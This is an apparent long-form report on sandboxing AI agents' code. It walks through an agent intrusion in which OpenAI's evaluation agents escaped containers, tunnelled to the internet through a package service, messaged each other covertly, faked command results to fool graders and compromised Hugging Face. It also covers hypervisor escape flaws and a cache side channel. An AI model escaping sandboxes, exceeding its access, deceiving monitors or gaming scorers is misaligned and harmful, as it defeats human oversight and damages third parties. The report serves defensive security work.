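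Finding such flaws has also become cheaper. Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days and spent less than $700 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did much of the analysis. That figure excludes the time the researchers spent directing the search and checking the results, but it is far less than the $50,000 that Vercel paid for the flaw or the $250,000 that Google paid for Januscape.

### Sharing a processor

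Two VMs can affect each other without any software flaw. Programs on the same processor compete for its caches, the small stores of fast memory that hold recently used data, so one program can measurably slow another down. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents in separate microVMs, when asked, could signal to one another through shared hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*.

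A channel like this needs a cooperating program at each end. It matters for agents because monitoring network traffic won't detect it. Attacks such as Spectre are more dangerous because they don't need the victim's cooperation.

Operators can reduce both risks by not letting different customers share a processor core. Edera's founder, Alex Zenla, told LinuxInsider that her company's product eliminates such attacks because every workload gets its own kernel, and that it can also tie each customer to particular cores. The claim about kernels is too strong, since VMs with separate kernels can still share a cache. Tying customers to cores helps because each core has its own caches, but cores on the same chip often share a larger cache as well. Reserving cores also wastes capacity, since nobody else can use a customer's cores while its agents wait for the model to respond.

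A dedicated host goes further and gives one customer a whole physical machine. This prevents leaks between customers through the processor, though that customer's own agents can still signal to one another. If ten customers each need 40% of a server, their work fills four servers when their VMs can share machines freely, but takes ten with dedicated hosts.

A middle option is to place VMs by sensitivity. The operator runs code from agents on one group of machines, which hold no important secrets, and keeps production databases and keys on another. This takes fewer machines than giving every customer a separate host, but the operator must classify each workload correctly. It also does little for a hosting company whose customers all have something valuable inside their sandboxes.

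### Giving a VM a graphics processor

KVM controls which memory a guest's programs can reach, but a GPU can read and write the computer's memory directly. A guest with direct control of a GPU could therefore try to use it to reach the host's memory. A hardware component called the IOMMU prevents this by limiting each device to the memory assigned to it, so isolation also depends on the IOMMU and its settings.

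Zenla says that GPU security is a decade behind that of ordinary processors. She points out that many GPU drivers are large, closed-source programs that run with the kernel's privileges, so a flaw in one can expose all of the host kernel's memory. This is a strong objection to containers and gVisor, which use the driver in the host kernel. When a virtual machine has direct access to the GPU, the driver normally runs inside the guest, so a flaw there does less harm. But the guest can then send any command to the GPU, a complicated device with its own memory and software. The operator must also clear and reset the GPU before another customer uses it.

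Direct GPU access rules out Firecracker, so the operator has to trust a different virtual machine monitor, possibly one as large as QEMU. Edera uses a hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware and controls the IOMMU itself, so GPU access doesn't go through QEMU. Involving less code should mean fewer flaws, but Zenla is describing her own product, and the interview includes no tests of its isolation. A simpler precaution is to give all the GPUs in a machine to one customer at a time.

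### When do two layers multiply?

Vercel said that its container and microVM put a customer's code "two layers removed from the host". Multiplying the two layers' chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if the failures are independent. In that case, if each layer had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year would be 0.25%, or one in 400.

That calculation is right only if the failures are independent. The general formula is:

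P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose that one percentage point of each layer's 5% comes from a single flaw that would defeat both, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. In the 99% of cases without the shared flaw, each layer then fails with a probability of 0.04/0.99. The chance that both fail is:

0.01 + 0.99 × (0.04/0.99)² ≈ 0.0116

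| How the two layers fail | Chance that both fail in a year |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.25% |
| With a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 1.2% |
| Always together | 5% |

In the middle case, the shared flaw accounts for most of the risk. If the operator halved the chance of each of the other failures, the total would fall only from 1.16% to 1.04%. Removing the shared flaw would cut the total to about 0.16%.

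These percentages are invented, but real layers share weaknesses. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls Firecracker's jailer "a second line of defense" in case a user escapes from the microVM. The jailer can serve that purpose if the flaw is in Firecracker, but a flaw in the host kernel could defeat both layers. (The bulletin announces a flaw in the jailer that could have let an attacker overwrite files on the host.) A container inside a microVM relies on the guest kernel, which is separate from the host kernel but usually also Linux, so both may contain the same error. gVisor inside a VM is a better combination because its Sentry shares no code with Linux.

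If the agent starts with root, it already controls the guest kernel, so the first layer has failed and the chance of an escape rises to 1 × 0.05, or 5%.

Layers that share no code can still fail together because the same attacker is working on both. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that AI-assisted analysis could soon search every neglected part of old software at once. A better AI model would then weaken every layer in the same year. Layers can also fail together when administrators are slow, since they probably leave both unpatched.

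### A separate machine for the most valuable systems

The PwnEscape flaw existed long before anyone reported it, and Cybernews concluded from it that KVM's virtual machines "were never truly isolated". The same could be said of almost any software boundary with an undiscovered flaw, and that conclusion doesn't help anyone choose between a container and a VM.

Judging by the flaws of 2026, VMs still seem safer than containers. Januscape and the November flaw both needed nested virtualization, which an operator can usually turn off, while PwnEscape needed only ordinary networking. By the formula used earlier for container hosts, if each flaw takes 14 days to patch, a VM host would be exposed for roughly 11% of the year with three usable flaws a year, or 4% with one. A container host with six would be exposed for 21%. The count of three includes only flaws that became public, and AI tools may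 well find more. Cybernews had earlier reported experts' advice to run untrusted code in microVMs, and PwnEscape is a reason to patch and isolate those hosts better rather than go back to containers.

PwnEscape shows a weakness in a common way of applying the rule, which is to ask which kernel handles the code's system calls. That test works for a container, but for a VM it misses the other work the host kernel does for the guest. Vercel's guests had their own kernels, but the host kernel still had to process their packets.

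That makes a good case for the hardware version of the rule where a single escape would be intolerable. Model weights, the keys that sign a company's software, and the systems that control its other servers belong on physical machines that never run an agent's code, so an attacker who escaped from a VM would find none of them on the host. For most other work, a patched microVM host with nested virtualization off and no secrets of its own is a reasonable choice, and much cheaper than a separate physical machine for every agent.

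## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about the rule?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without escaping from any virtual machine to its host, as far as OpenAI reports. They reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents used a Linux kernel flaw to escape that service's container. So a shared kernel failed to contain agents, but in a container where nobody had meant to run their code.

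OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their review ends on 13 July and does not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the details of the kernel escape come from OpenAI alone.

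### Where the agents ran

The agents worked in a research system that OpenAI calls container-as-a-service. Each training or evaluation run got its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python and a browser. OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. OpenAI mentions a "parent virtual machine" around the ExploitGym sandbox, so at least some of these containers ran inside VMs.

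Agents need packages, but OpenAI didn't want the agents' containers to contact public registries directly. So it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores packages and fetches missing ones from outside. Artifactory also ran in containers, on servers in a Kubernetes cluster.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the separate containers and network controls a reasonable design. Horatau thinks the problem was that every agent could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. Many runs also used the same login, so Artifactory treated them as one user.

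### Two months of warning signs

The trouble began in training, weeks before the July evaluations. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet with files from the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to break through Artifactory and failed, but left a stray file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found the note. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using Artifactory as a message board and making forbidden connections.

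On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym exploited another flaw and gained administrator access to Artifactory. Three days later they were running their own commands inside it.

A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning on 27 June. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't have to stop. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic made Artifactory unavailable. An investigation then found an unauthorised administrator account and add-on scripts that could run commands. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt copy running early the next day. It removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known weak points, and restarted the cyber evaluations on 7 July.

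OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The scripts were the most important signal for the rule. From 5 July, OpenAI had evidence that agents could run code inside Artifactory. It had two weeks to ask what else was on the same servers before agents broke out onto one of them.

### The route to the internet

The rebuilt service contained the agents for less than two days. They found a different, previously unknown flaw and reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

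OpenAI's network rules stopped the containers from connecting to outside addresses but let them connect to Artifactory, which needed outside access to fetch packages. The flaw let agents make outside requests through Artifactory, which Dubach describes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* as an allowed dependency becoming "an Internet path."

Giving each agent its own kernel wouldn't have closed this route, because a microVM's host still forwards any network request that the rules allow.

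Separate kernels wouldn't have stopped the agents from using a message board either, since they could all write to the same service. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### Root in the virtual machine around the sandbox

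On 9 July, an agent gained root in the VM around its test sandbox, and a second agent did the same later that night. The second agent then tried to reach the internet from the VM, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. It reached the internet only by going through Artifactory, as other agents had done since the previous day. Root in the VM was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for internet access.

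The boundary between the container and the VM failed. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cause was a kernel flaw or a bad setting, and it reports no escape from the VM to the host machine. An organisation that follows the rule should be able to tolerate a failure like this, because it keeps everything valuable out of the VM.

This VM may not have been empty, though. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents escaped their container and replaced part of the system that carried out their tool calls. They could then appear to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts contain results that agents faked this way, all in small and obvious tests. The part they replaced presumably ran in the same VM.

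OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the transcripts they reviewed. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither group reconciles them. When something goes wrong, investigators rely on the record of what an agent did. That makes the record valuable, so the rule implies that the software producing it should run on a different kernel from the agent's code.

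### Modal's customer

Once online, the agents found a machine to work from at Modal, a cloud company that runs sandboxes for its customers. One customer had left a sandbox open, so anyone on the internet could run code in it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's AI agents compromised a customer at second tech firm Modal* cites an Axios report that links the sandbox to CyberGym, a test of AI hacking skills from the Berkeley group behind ExploitGym.

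The agents gained root in the customer's container on 9 July. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said that "Modal's platform or isolation were not compromised in any way", according to Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026). OpenAI quotes the same assurance without disputing it.

If Bubna is right, Modal met the aim of the tenant version of the rule, because someone with root in one customer's sandbox didn't reach the other customers. But this is weak evidence that Modal's boundary is strong, because neither company describes an attempt to break it. The agents had little reason to try, since the container already gave them an open internet connection. They used the container as their base for the whole campaign, and later used stolen credentials to connect it to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network protection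 around the company's source code.

### Hugging Face's production nodes

Hugging Face hosts datasets that its users upload, and programs called workers read those datasets to display them. On 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that made a worker expose the credentials in its environment variables. Later that day, they got workers to run commands.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 workers, gained root on at least one production node (a server in a Kubernetes cluster), and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to concern ExploitGym and CyberGym. This comes from the company's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s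 Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents used the worker's cluster permissions to get from the worker to its node, and OpenAI mentions no kernel flaw. A VM around the worker would have helped only if its owner had also removed those permissions, since code that is allowed to request a privileged container from the cluster doesn't need to escape its own. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) includes among its repairs stricter rules about what can run on its clusters, which address this problem more directly than a separate kernel would.

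Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using a system that sorts security alerts with language models. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.

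The companies and the outside reviewers also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Keeping the solutions off Hugging Face might therefore not have protected the company.

### Out of the package service's container

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. At 15:59, agents used a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362, to gain root on the server running one of Artifactory's containers. The flaw was recent but already public, and the agents adapted an existing attack for the server. OpenAI doesn't say how long a fix had been available. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five hours after the alert.

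The rule exists to prevent this failure. Artifactory's container shared a kernel with its host, so agents that controlled the package service needed only one unpatched flaw to take control of the server. From there, they could move through the connected systems.

OpenAI's timetable suggests that the kernel flaw wasn't to blame for everything that happened that day. By 14:43, more than an hour before the kernel escape, agents had already read 956 secrets from the company's central credential store, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. OpenAI says the agents began with tokens from the file system of a "compromised worker", but doesn't explain how they compromised it.

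In a separate run on the same day, agents powered by a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory's storage. They used it to make themselves administrators again without exploiting a kernel flaw. Horatau attributes the agents' later control of the whole cluster to this key, but OpenAI's wording could also mean that the kernel escape gave them that control.

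### The order of 20 July

On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the research system to run in a microVM. It also cut off all outbound network access at first, blocked the agents from Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from the system.

The microVM order is strong evidence that OpenAI now considers containers inadequate for this work, but it would have changed little on its own. Agents in microVMs could still have used Artifactory to reach the internet and talk to one another. The order also applied to the workloads, whereas the kernel escape happened in Artifactory, a service they used. Removing Artifactory dealt with that problem, and the network ban closed other routes.

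It is also unclear how much the order changed for the ExploitGym containers, which already ran inside a VM. A microVM for each workload would separate any containers or parts of the test system that shared that VM, but the gain would be smaller if each VM held only one container. OpenAI's long-term design keeps both the VMs and the network limits.

### What the first accounts left out

Early reports could give the impression that a sound sandbox failed because of an unlucky bug. Schneier quotes a summary in which Hugging Face attributed the escape to an unknown flaw in the package service. On 28 July, Willison (2026) was still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agent had escaped. Modal's assurance, reported in the press at about the same time, concerned Modal's own platform, not OpenAI's sandbox.

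Some outsiders already blamed the design. Sanjay Beri, the head of the security company Netskope, asked in Business Standard, "How can that thing not be put in a proper sandbox?"

OpenAI's August report mostly supports the critics. Artifactory did have a previously unknown flaw, but agents had already broken the same service in two other ways since May. Although a heading in the report still describes the evaluations as running in "a secure environment", OpenAI acknowledges that denying agents direct internet access "proved insufficient" when they could reach shared services and other indirect paths. It has since redesigned the research system, which suggests that the problem went beyond a single bug.

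### Which services does the rule cover?

The rule has to cover every service that an agent can make execute code, including services that nobody set up for that purpose. Read literally, the rule arguably allowed OpenAI's design, at least for agents whose containers had VMs around them, because the agents' code ran separately from Artifactory. But by 29 June agent-directed code was running inside Artifactory, and the cluster beneath it gave access to valuable credentials.

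Hugging Face's workers had a similar weakness. They were meant to read data, but the wrong data could make them run commands next to production credentials.

Almost any service could have an undiscovered flaw that lets an agent run code, so a strict reading of the rule would cover everything an agent can reach. It is more practical to start with services that interpret what they receive, such as package stores, build systems, document converters and programs that accept add-on scripts. A service that only reports the time is much less of a concern. For each service that interprets its input, the operator should check what else shares its kernel and which credentials the service holds.

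An operator could give the agents read-only access to a copy of the package store, kept in a VM with no credentials or internet connection. A separate program, which the agents can't contact, would add approved packages to it. The agents then couldn't use the store to leave each other messages or reach the internet, and anything that took over the store would find little of value there. The drawback is that agents could install only approved packages.

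Package stores are also dangerous because other machines run what they supply. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted container image (the set of files from which a container starts) in Artifactory with one of their own. Any test machine that fetched it would have run the agents' code without the agents having to escape anything. OpenAI found no evidence that a machine did so. Giving Artifactory a separate kernel wouldn't have helped here, but having machines check the signature of each image they use might have.

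### Did the network matter more than the kernel?

Much of this evidence supports an objection to the rule, which is that network access and credentials mattered more than kernels. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* breaks the attack on Hugging Face into seven steps, which rely on permitted network paths, stolen credentials and excessive permissions. None of the steps needs a kernel flaw. Akamai sells network security, but OpenAI's account supports Akamai's description. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also says that exposed credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the agents could run code.

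The objection is right about the attack on Hugging Face, where a separate kernel for each agent would probably have changed nothing. It is less convincing as a reason to neglect kernels, because each control limits a different step:

| Date | Boundary that failed | What the agents gained | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Separation between runs | A message board | Separate logins and storage for each run |
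| 26 May, and again from 8 July | Limits on network access | The internet | A package service that can't reach outside addresses for an agent |
| 9 July | The container inside the test VM | Root in the VM | A separate kernel for each container |
| 11 July | Hugging Face's dataset processing | Production credentials | Workers without production credentials |
| 11 July | Permissions in Hugging Face's cluster | Root on a production node | Narrower permissions |
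| 19 July | The kernel beneath Artifactory | Root on a server at OpenAI | A VM around the service, or a faster patch |

A separate kernel is the most direct remedy in two of the six rows, and in one of those the cause is uncertain. SANS stresses credentials heavily, but it also lists "isolate what executes code" among its main lessons.

Some invented numbers show why the order of work matters. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of finding a way out through the network and, independently, a 5% chance of finding one through the kernel. The chance that it finds at least one is:

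1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%

Closing only the network route lowers the risk to 5%, compared with 30% for closing only the kernel route. An operator who can make only one improvement should therefore start with the network, as NVIDIA's ranking implies. After that, all the remaining risk in the example comes from the kernel.

The two routes weren't really independent in July. The agents looked up a public kernel flaw and retrieved an attack for it, which would have been harder without internet access, so better network limits might also have delayed the kernel escape. Conversely, in the OpenShell design that Red Hat criticised, an agent that takes over the kernel can switch off the network limits.

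## How do organisations enforce the separation on their servers?

OpenAI's microVM order of 20 July was an emergency measure, and by August the company had a longer-term design. Several other organisations have described how they keep agent code apart from the rest of their servers. Some of these accounts cover products for customers rather than internal systems.

### What companies have published

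Under OpenAI's new design, high-risk or untrusted model code must run in a VM-based sandbox. OpenAI assumes that agents may take over any single workload, service or machine, so two separate layers limit each sandbox's network connections, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. If an agent escapes its VM and disables the limits at the sandbox, the cluster's limits should still hold.

High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though some can use a service that supplies cached web content. Other research workloads may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case. The service could become a weak point. On 26 May, agents used WebCache, which then gave research workloads controlled internet access, to set up their own web proxy on Hugging Face. The plan doesn't say whether OpenAI has kept WebCache or replaced it.

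The August requirement also seems narrower than the July order, which covered every workload in the research system. Somebody now has to decide which code is high-risk or untrusted, and the plan includes no method for doing so. The trouble in May began during a training run, with a spreadsheet task that few people would have called high-risk. OpenAI was also still isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, and it gave no completion date.

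Anthropic runs the code that Claude writes in its claude.ai chat service in gVisor containers on isolated infrastructure. Each session gets its own temporary file system. Anthropic spent most of its preparation on ordinary security work, such as network settings and logins between internal services, and concentrated its reviews on the parts it had built itself. It reasoned that skilled attackers had tested gVisor for years but nobody had tested the new parts. Experience so far supports this. Anthropic says that gVisor and its hypervisors have been dependable and that the part that failed was a proxy it had built. In its description of claude.ai, Anthropic doesn't say whether different customers' containers share a machine. If they do, the separation between customers depends on gVisor alone.

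Google sells the separation as a product called Agent Sandbox. Royal and Hockin (2026), in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone*, announced its general release in May 2026 for GKE, Google's Kubernetes service. Customers still have to configure it. Google Cloud's *Agent Sandbox CRDs* lists network rules as an optional part of a sandbox's template, so customers should check what applies when they leave them out. For Microsoft's cloud, an example in the Kubernetes project's documentation puts each agent in a Kata microVM on dedicated machines. Neither the CRD page nor the Kubernetes example shows how Google or Microsoft runs its own agents.

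Amazon's 2020 paper on Firecracker explains in detail how Lambda separates customers' programs, but it predates Amazon's agent services and doesn't cover how they work. Among the specialist providers, Vercel says it uses Firecracker with a container inside. According to Augment Code, another software vendor, Modal runs its sandboxes on gVisor, and one customer's weekend event led to as many as 20,000 of them running at once. If that is right, gVisor can operate at a large scale, though the figure doesn't show whether it is secure.

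### Where the control loop runs

The harness that calls the model can run separately from the code, as it does in Hawk, the system METR uses to test AI agents. A trusted process called the runner contains the agent's control loop and makes every call to the model. The agent's commands run in a sandbox that has no key for the model and can't make outside connections unless someone permits them. The runner doesn't hold the model provider's key either. It uses a short-lived login to a proxy, and Hawk rejects any configuration that contains a key.

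In the chart example, the harness would send the script and a copy of the spreadsheet into the sandbox and receive the printed output, any error messages and the finished image. If the control loop ran inside the sandbox, the sandbox would also need a login for the model and a connection to it, and hostile code could use both. The split can also make a product more reliable. Anthropic moved the control loop of Claude Cowork, a desktop product, out of its VM because a failed VM had made the whole product unusable.

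The harness then becomes a valuable system itself. METR's runner, for instance, has open internet access, so code that took it over could send data anywhere. Anything that comes back from the sandbox could be used in an attack. Output text can contain instructions for the model, and a file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. Storing the chart as a file carries little risk, but a service that makes thumbnails from it would interpret untrusted data, as Hugging Face's workers did.

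The operator also needs reliable records. Zvonko Kaiser, the NVIDIA engineer on Superuser's panel, doubted that anyone can trust an agent's own account of what it does. Janet Kuo of Google said the logging system should be completely outside the sandbox. An outside log is necessary but may not be enough. In July, OpenAI's agents faked the results of their own commands, and an outside log would have recorded the fakes because those were the results it received. The operator needs separate evidence, such as the network gateway's record of connections.

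*Containing the Autonomous Operator* divides the system further for agents that manage a Kubernetes cluster. Its design gives the cluster's credentials to separate tool servers. The agent has no network route to the API server, which receives every request to change the cluster. To run fewer copies of a program, the agent sends a request to a tool server, and a gateway first checks the details, such as how many copies would remain.

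### A Kubernetes deployment, step by step

Suppose the analyst's company wants to offer the chart agent to all its staff, on the same Kubernetes cluster as its sales database. The Kubernetes project has an add-on for such work, also called Agent Sandbox, and Google's product builds on it. An administrator writes a template, and each session claims a sandbox made from it. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the add-on creates, pauses and deletes sandboxes but leaves the isolation to gVisor or Kata.

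The company begins by classifying its workloads. It puts the chart scripts in a separate group from the database because the model writes them as needed, whereas staff chose the database's code in advance. Services that might run something an agent sends them, such as a package store, belong with the scripts. Kaiser would go further and sandbox every workload that its owner doesn't trust completely, which he says is all of them. Few companies could afford that, so most will have to choose which workloads to sandbox.

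Next, the company reserves some nodes for agent code. Kubernetes normally puts a pod on any node with enough room, so a chart script could end up on the same node as the database. The administrator marks the reserved nodes with a "taint", which keeps away the database and every other pod that lacks a matching "toleration". The toleration only allows the agent's pods to use the reserved nodes, so they could still run next to the database. To prevent this, they need a node selector, a setting that restricts them to the reserved nodes. The administrator should also check programs that run on every node, such as log collectors, because they may hold credentials.

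The agent's pods also need an isolating runtime. According to the Kubernetes project's guide to Kata, one field in the pod's settings selects it, and gVisor uses the same field. The add-on's getting-started example omits this field, so on a cluster with ordinary settings it creates a "Sandbox" that runs on the host's kernel.

People will forget to set such a field. If they leave it out of one deployment in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 deployments runs on the host kernel is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The company therefore has the API server check every request, at a stage called admission, and refuse any without the field. Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* provides a ready-made policy that refuses any Sandbox that lacks gVisor or the settings for the reserved nodes, has access to the host's folders, or runs in privileged mode. The same checks apply to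 helper containers that start before the main one, because somebody could otherwise hide a privileged container among them.

The project tests the policy with one acceptable request and 17 faulty ones. They show that the API server refuses bad settings, but they don't test gVisor itself. The policy covers only requests for a Sandbox, so a script in an ordinary pod would bypass it. The company needs a similar policy for ordinary pods and shouldn't let the harness create pods anywhere else. Admission doesn't affect sandboxes already running when the policy took effect, so somebody has to find and replace those.

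The company then withholds service credentials. By default, Kubernetes gives each pod a token for logging in to the API server. The template turns this off, and the admission policy blocks attempts to add a token by hand. This addresses the weakness at Hugging Face, where agents used a worker's cluster permissions to reach its node.

The network blocks traffic in both directions by default. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets the agent reach only the gateway, the model and the DNS service. Its sandboxes usually get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the traffic goes through a proxy that inspects it, and a person has to approve it. The chart script needs exchange rates, but the harness can fetch them and pass them in.

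If the script has to query the sales service, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the password. The proxy should run on a node outside the reserved group, and it has to check what each request does. In an incident with Claude Cowork, a planted file caused Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was Anthropic's own. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function on it. The sales proxy should therefore permit only requests for monthly totals and refuse any login that the script supplies.

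Anthropic warns that code in its lightweight sandbox may be able to reach hosts that aren't on the list of allowed addresses, because the sandbox's proxy relies on the hostname the code supplies and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default.

Finally, the company destroys the sandbox after the session. The add-on can schedule the deletion, but it can also pause a sandbox, resume it later and keep its storage through restarts. Those features suit long projects but let data build up, so the company must delete the storage too. A new sandbox for each session is practical only if it starts quickly. According to Kubernetes (2026), starting a pool of sandboxes in advance "effectively" eliminates the delay. Sandboxes in the pool can become outdated while they wait, so the company has to replace them after each security update.

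Only some of these steps enforce the rule. The isolating runtime puts another kernel beneath the script, and the admission policy makes that runtime compulsory. The reserved nodes enforce the production version of the rule even if the runtime fails, because no production system shares the host kernel that the script then reaches. They also make the argument over gVisor less important. Withholding credentials, closing the network, using the proxy and deleting old sandboxes limit the damage a script can do, whether or not it escapes.

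The agents and the database still share an API server. A script that took over a reserved node could use the node's login to send requests to that server. A company that would lose more from a breach should give the agents a separate cluster. OpenAI goes further and wants agents to have few ways out of a cluster even if they take it over completely.

### How agent-written code reaches production

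The rule makes most sense for code that nobody has checked yet, because companies use coding agents to write production software and can't sensibly keep AI-generated code out of production for ever.

Suppose the analyst likes the chart and wants a new one every night. The agent submits its script as a pull request, a proposed change that waits in the company's code repository until somebody accepts it. Automated tests run the script in a sandbox, since it is still untrusted. A colleague reviews the script and the exact versions of the libraries it uses. A deployment service then installs the accepted version under its own account, and the script runs each night with a login that can only read sales totals.

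The deployment service needs a separate account because an agent with the deployment login could skip the review. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* applies the same idea to changes in a cluster. Its sample policy rejects an agent's request to delete a program, with a message to open a pull request instead. The API server enforces the policy, so an agent can't avoid it by bypassing the gateway. But the policy applies only to accounts in the agents' group. An agent that stole the deployment service's token would be treated as the deployment service, so agents must not have access to that token.

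The build needs the same care, because installing libraries and compiling can run code before anyone has approved it. The company can build the script in a sandbox with no publishing keys and have a separate service sign the result after the review.

A script that has passed these checks deserves about as much trust as a colleague's script that passed the same ones. That trust applies only to the version and libraries that were checked, so if the agent edits the script or a library changes, the new version is untrusted until somebody reviews it. A nightly job that uses a model to generate new code and runs it immediately stays under the rule permanently, because nobody reviews the code.

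Reviews can also be weaker than they look. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. A pull request usually gets more thought than a prompt, but a team that receives dozens a day from agents could also start approving them with less attention. Tests that the agent wrote are weak evidence, since they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task. A cautious company would keep the nightly script's permissions narrow even after the review.

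### Exceptions

Some jobs can't run in the standard sandbox, for example because they need direct access to a GPU or a kernel feature that gVisor lacks. The check can also reject sandboxes that the rule allows. The Kubernetes project's sample policy accepts only gVisor, so it would refuse a Kata sandbox that meets the strict reading of the rule. Correcting the policy is better than granting an exception for each Kata sandbox, which would get people used to asking for exceptions.

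OpenAI allows exceptions for live web access case by case, while Hawk bans keys in configurations without exception. A ban without exceptions is easier to enforce, but it works only if everyone has another way to do the job, as METR's users do through the runner.

If a company allows exceptions, it should record the workload, the reason, the systems at risk and the end date for each one. It should also make someone accountable for each exception. This should probably be the person responsible for the systems at risk, because the person who wants to run the job has a reason to play down the danger.

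Expiry dates keep the number of exceptions small. A company that grants two a month has 24 after a year if none expires, but only about two at any time if each lasts 30 days. The company also has to stop the workload on the expiry date, because restoring the admission policy affects only new requests.

### Testing the boundary

A sandbox's boundary can fail even when its settings are correct, so some organisations attack their own sandboxes. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to regularly test its research systems, including supporting services and network settings. It also wants to move towards having agents attack these systems continuously, but in August its security staff were still making the first assessments. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* introduces a tool that other organisations can use to test AI sandboxes.

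CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandboxes, which have seven layers of controls. The company ran and reported these tests itself. How much the result shows depends on the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each has probability p of escape, the chance of seeing no escape in n attempts is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. Even after 300 attempts without an escape, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1%. The result also applies only to the models tested. In SandboxEscapeBench, newer models with larger budgets solved scenarios that had defeated every earlier model.

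Hosts also need prompt patching, which is easier when sessions are short. An administrator can stop sending new sessions to a node, wait for the old ones to end, and restart the node with a fixed kernel. Suppose a company has 50 reserved nodes, sessions last at most two hours, and a restart takes ten minutes. If it patches five nodes at a time, it needs ten rounds of 2 hours 10 minutes, or just under 22 hours, and loses only a tenth of its capacity during that time. If its sandboxes ran for weeks, the company would have to either interrupt work or leave the flaw unpatched until they finished.

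Alerts help only if somebody acts on them promptly, and OpenAI's staff didn't on 19 July. The company now has monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If the alert at 12:03 that day had led to a pause within an hour, the runs would have stopped almost three hours before the kernel escape at 15:59.

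OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The company reached this conclusion, which may well be correct, after it knew what the agents had done. OpenAI is also adding tripwires (decoys that no legitimate program should touch), which may give clearer signals.

### Scoring sandboxes in seven layers

Buyers have trouble comparing sandboxes because vendors use the word for very different things. In March 2026 the blogger georgebuilds proposed a common scoring system in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*. It rates the strength of each of seven layers from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the code can ignore the limit, 2 means other software enforces it, 3 means the kernel enforces it, and 4 means the thing an attacker would need isn't there. A separate score shows how finely the operator can adjust each limit.

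The table gives the strength scores for E2B, a hosting service that uses Firecracker, and Warden, a tool that controls what agents do. To combine two products, georgebuilds takes the higher score in each layer.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Files | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
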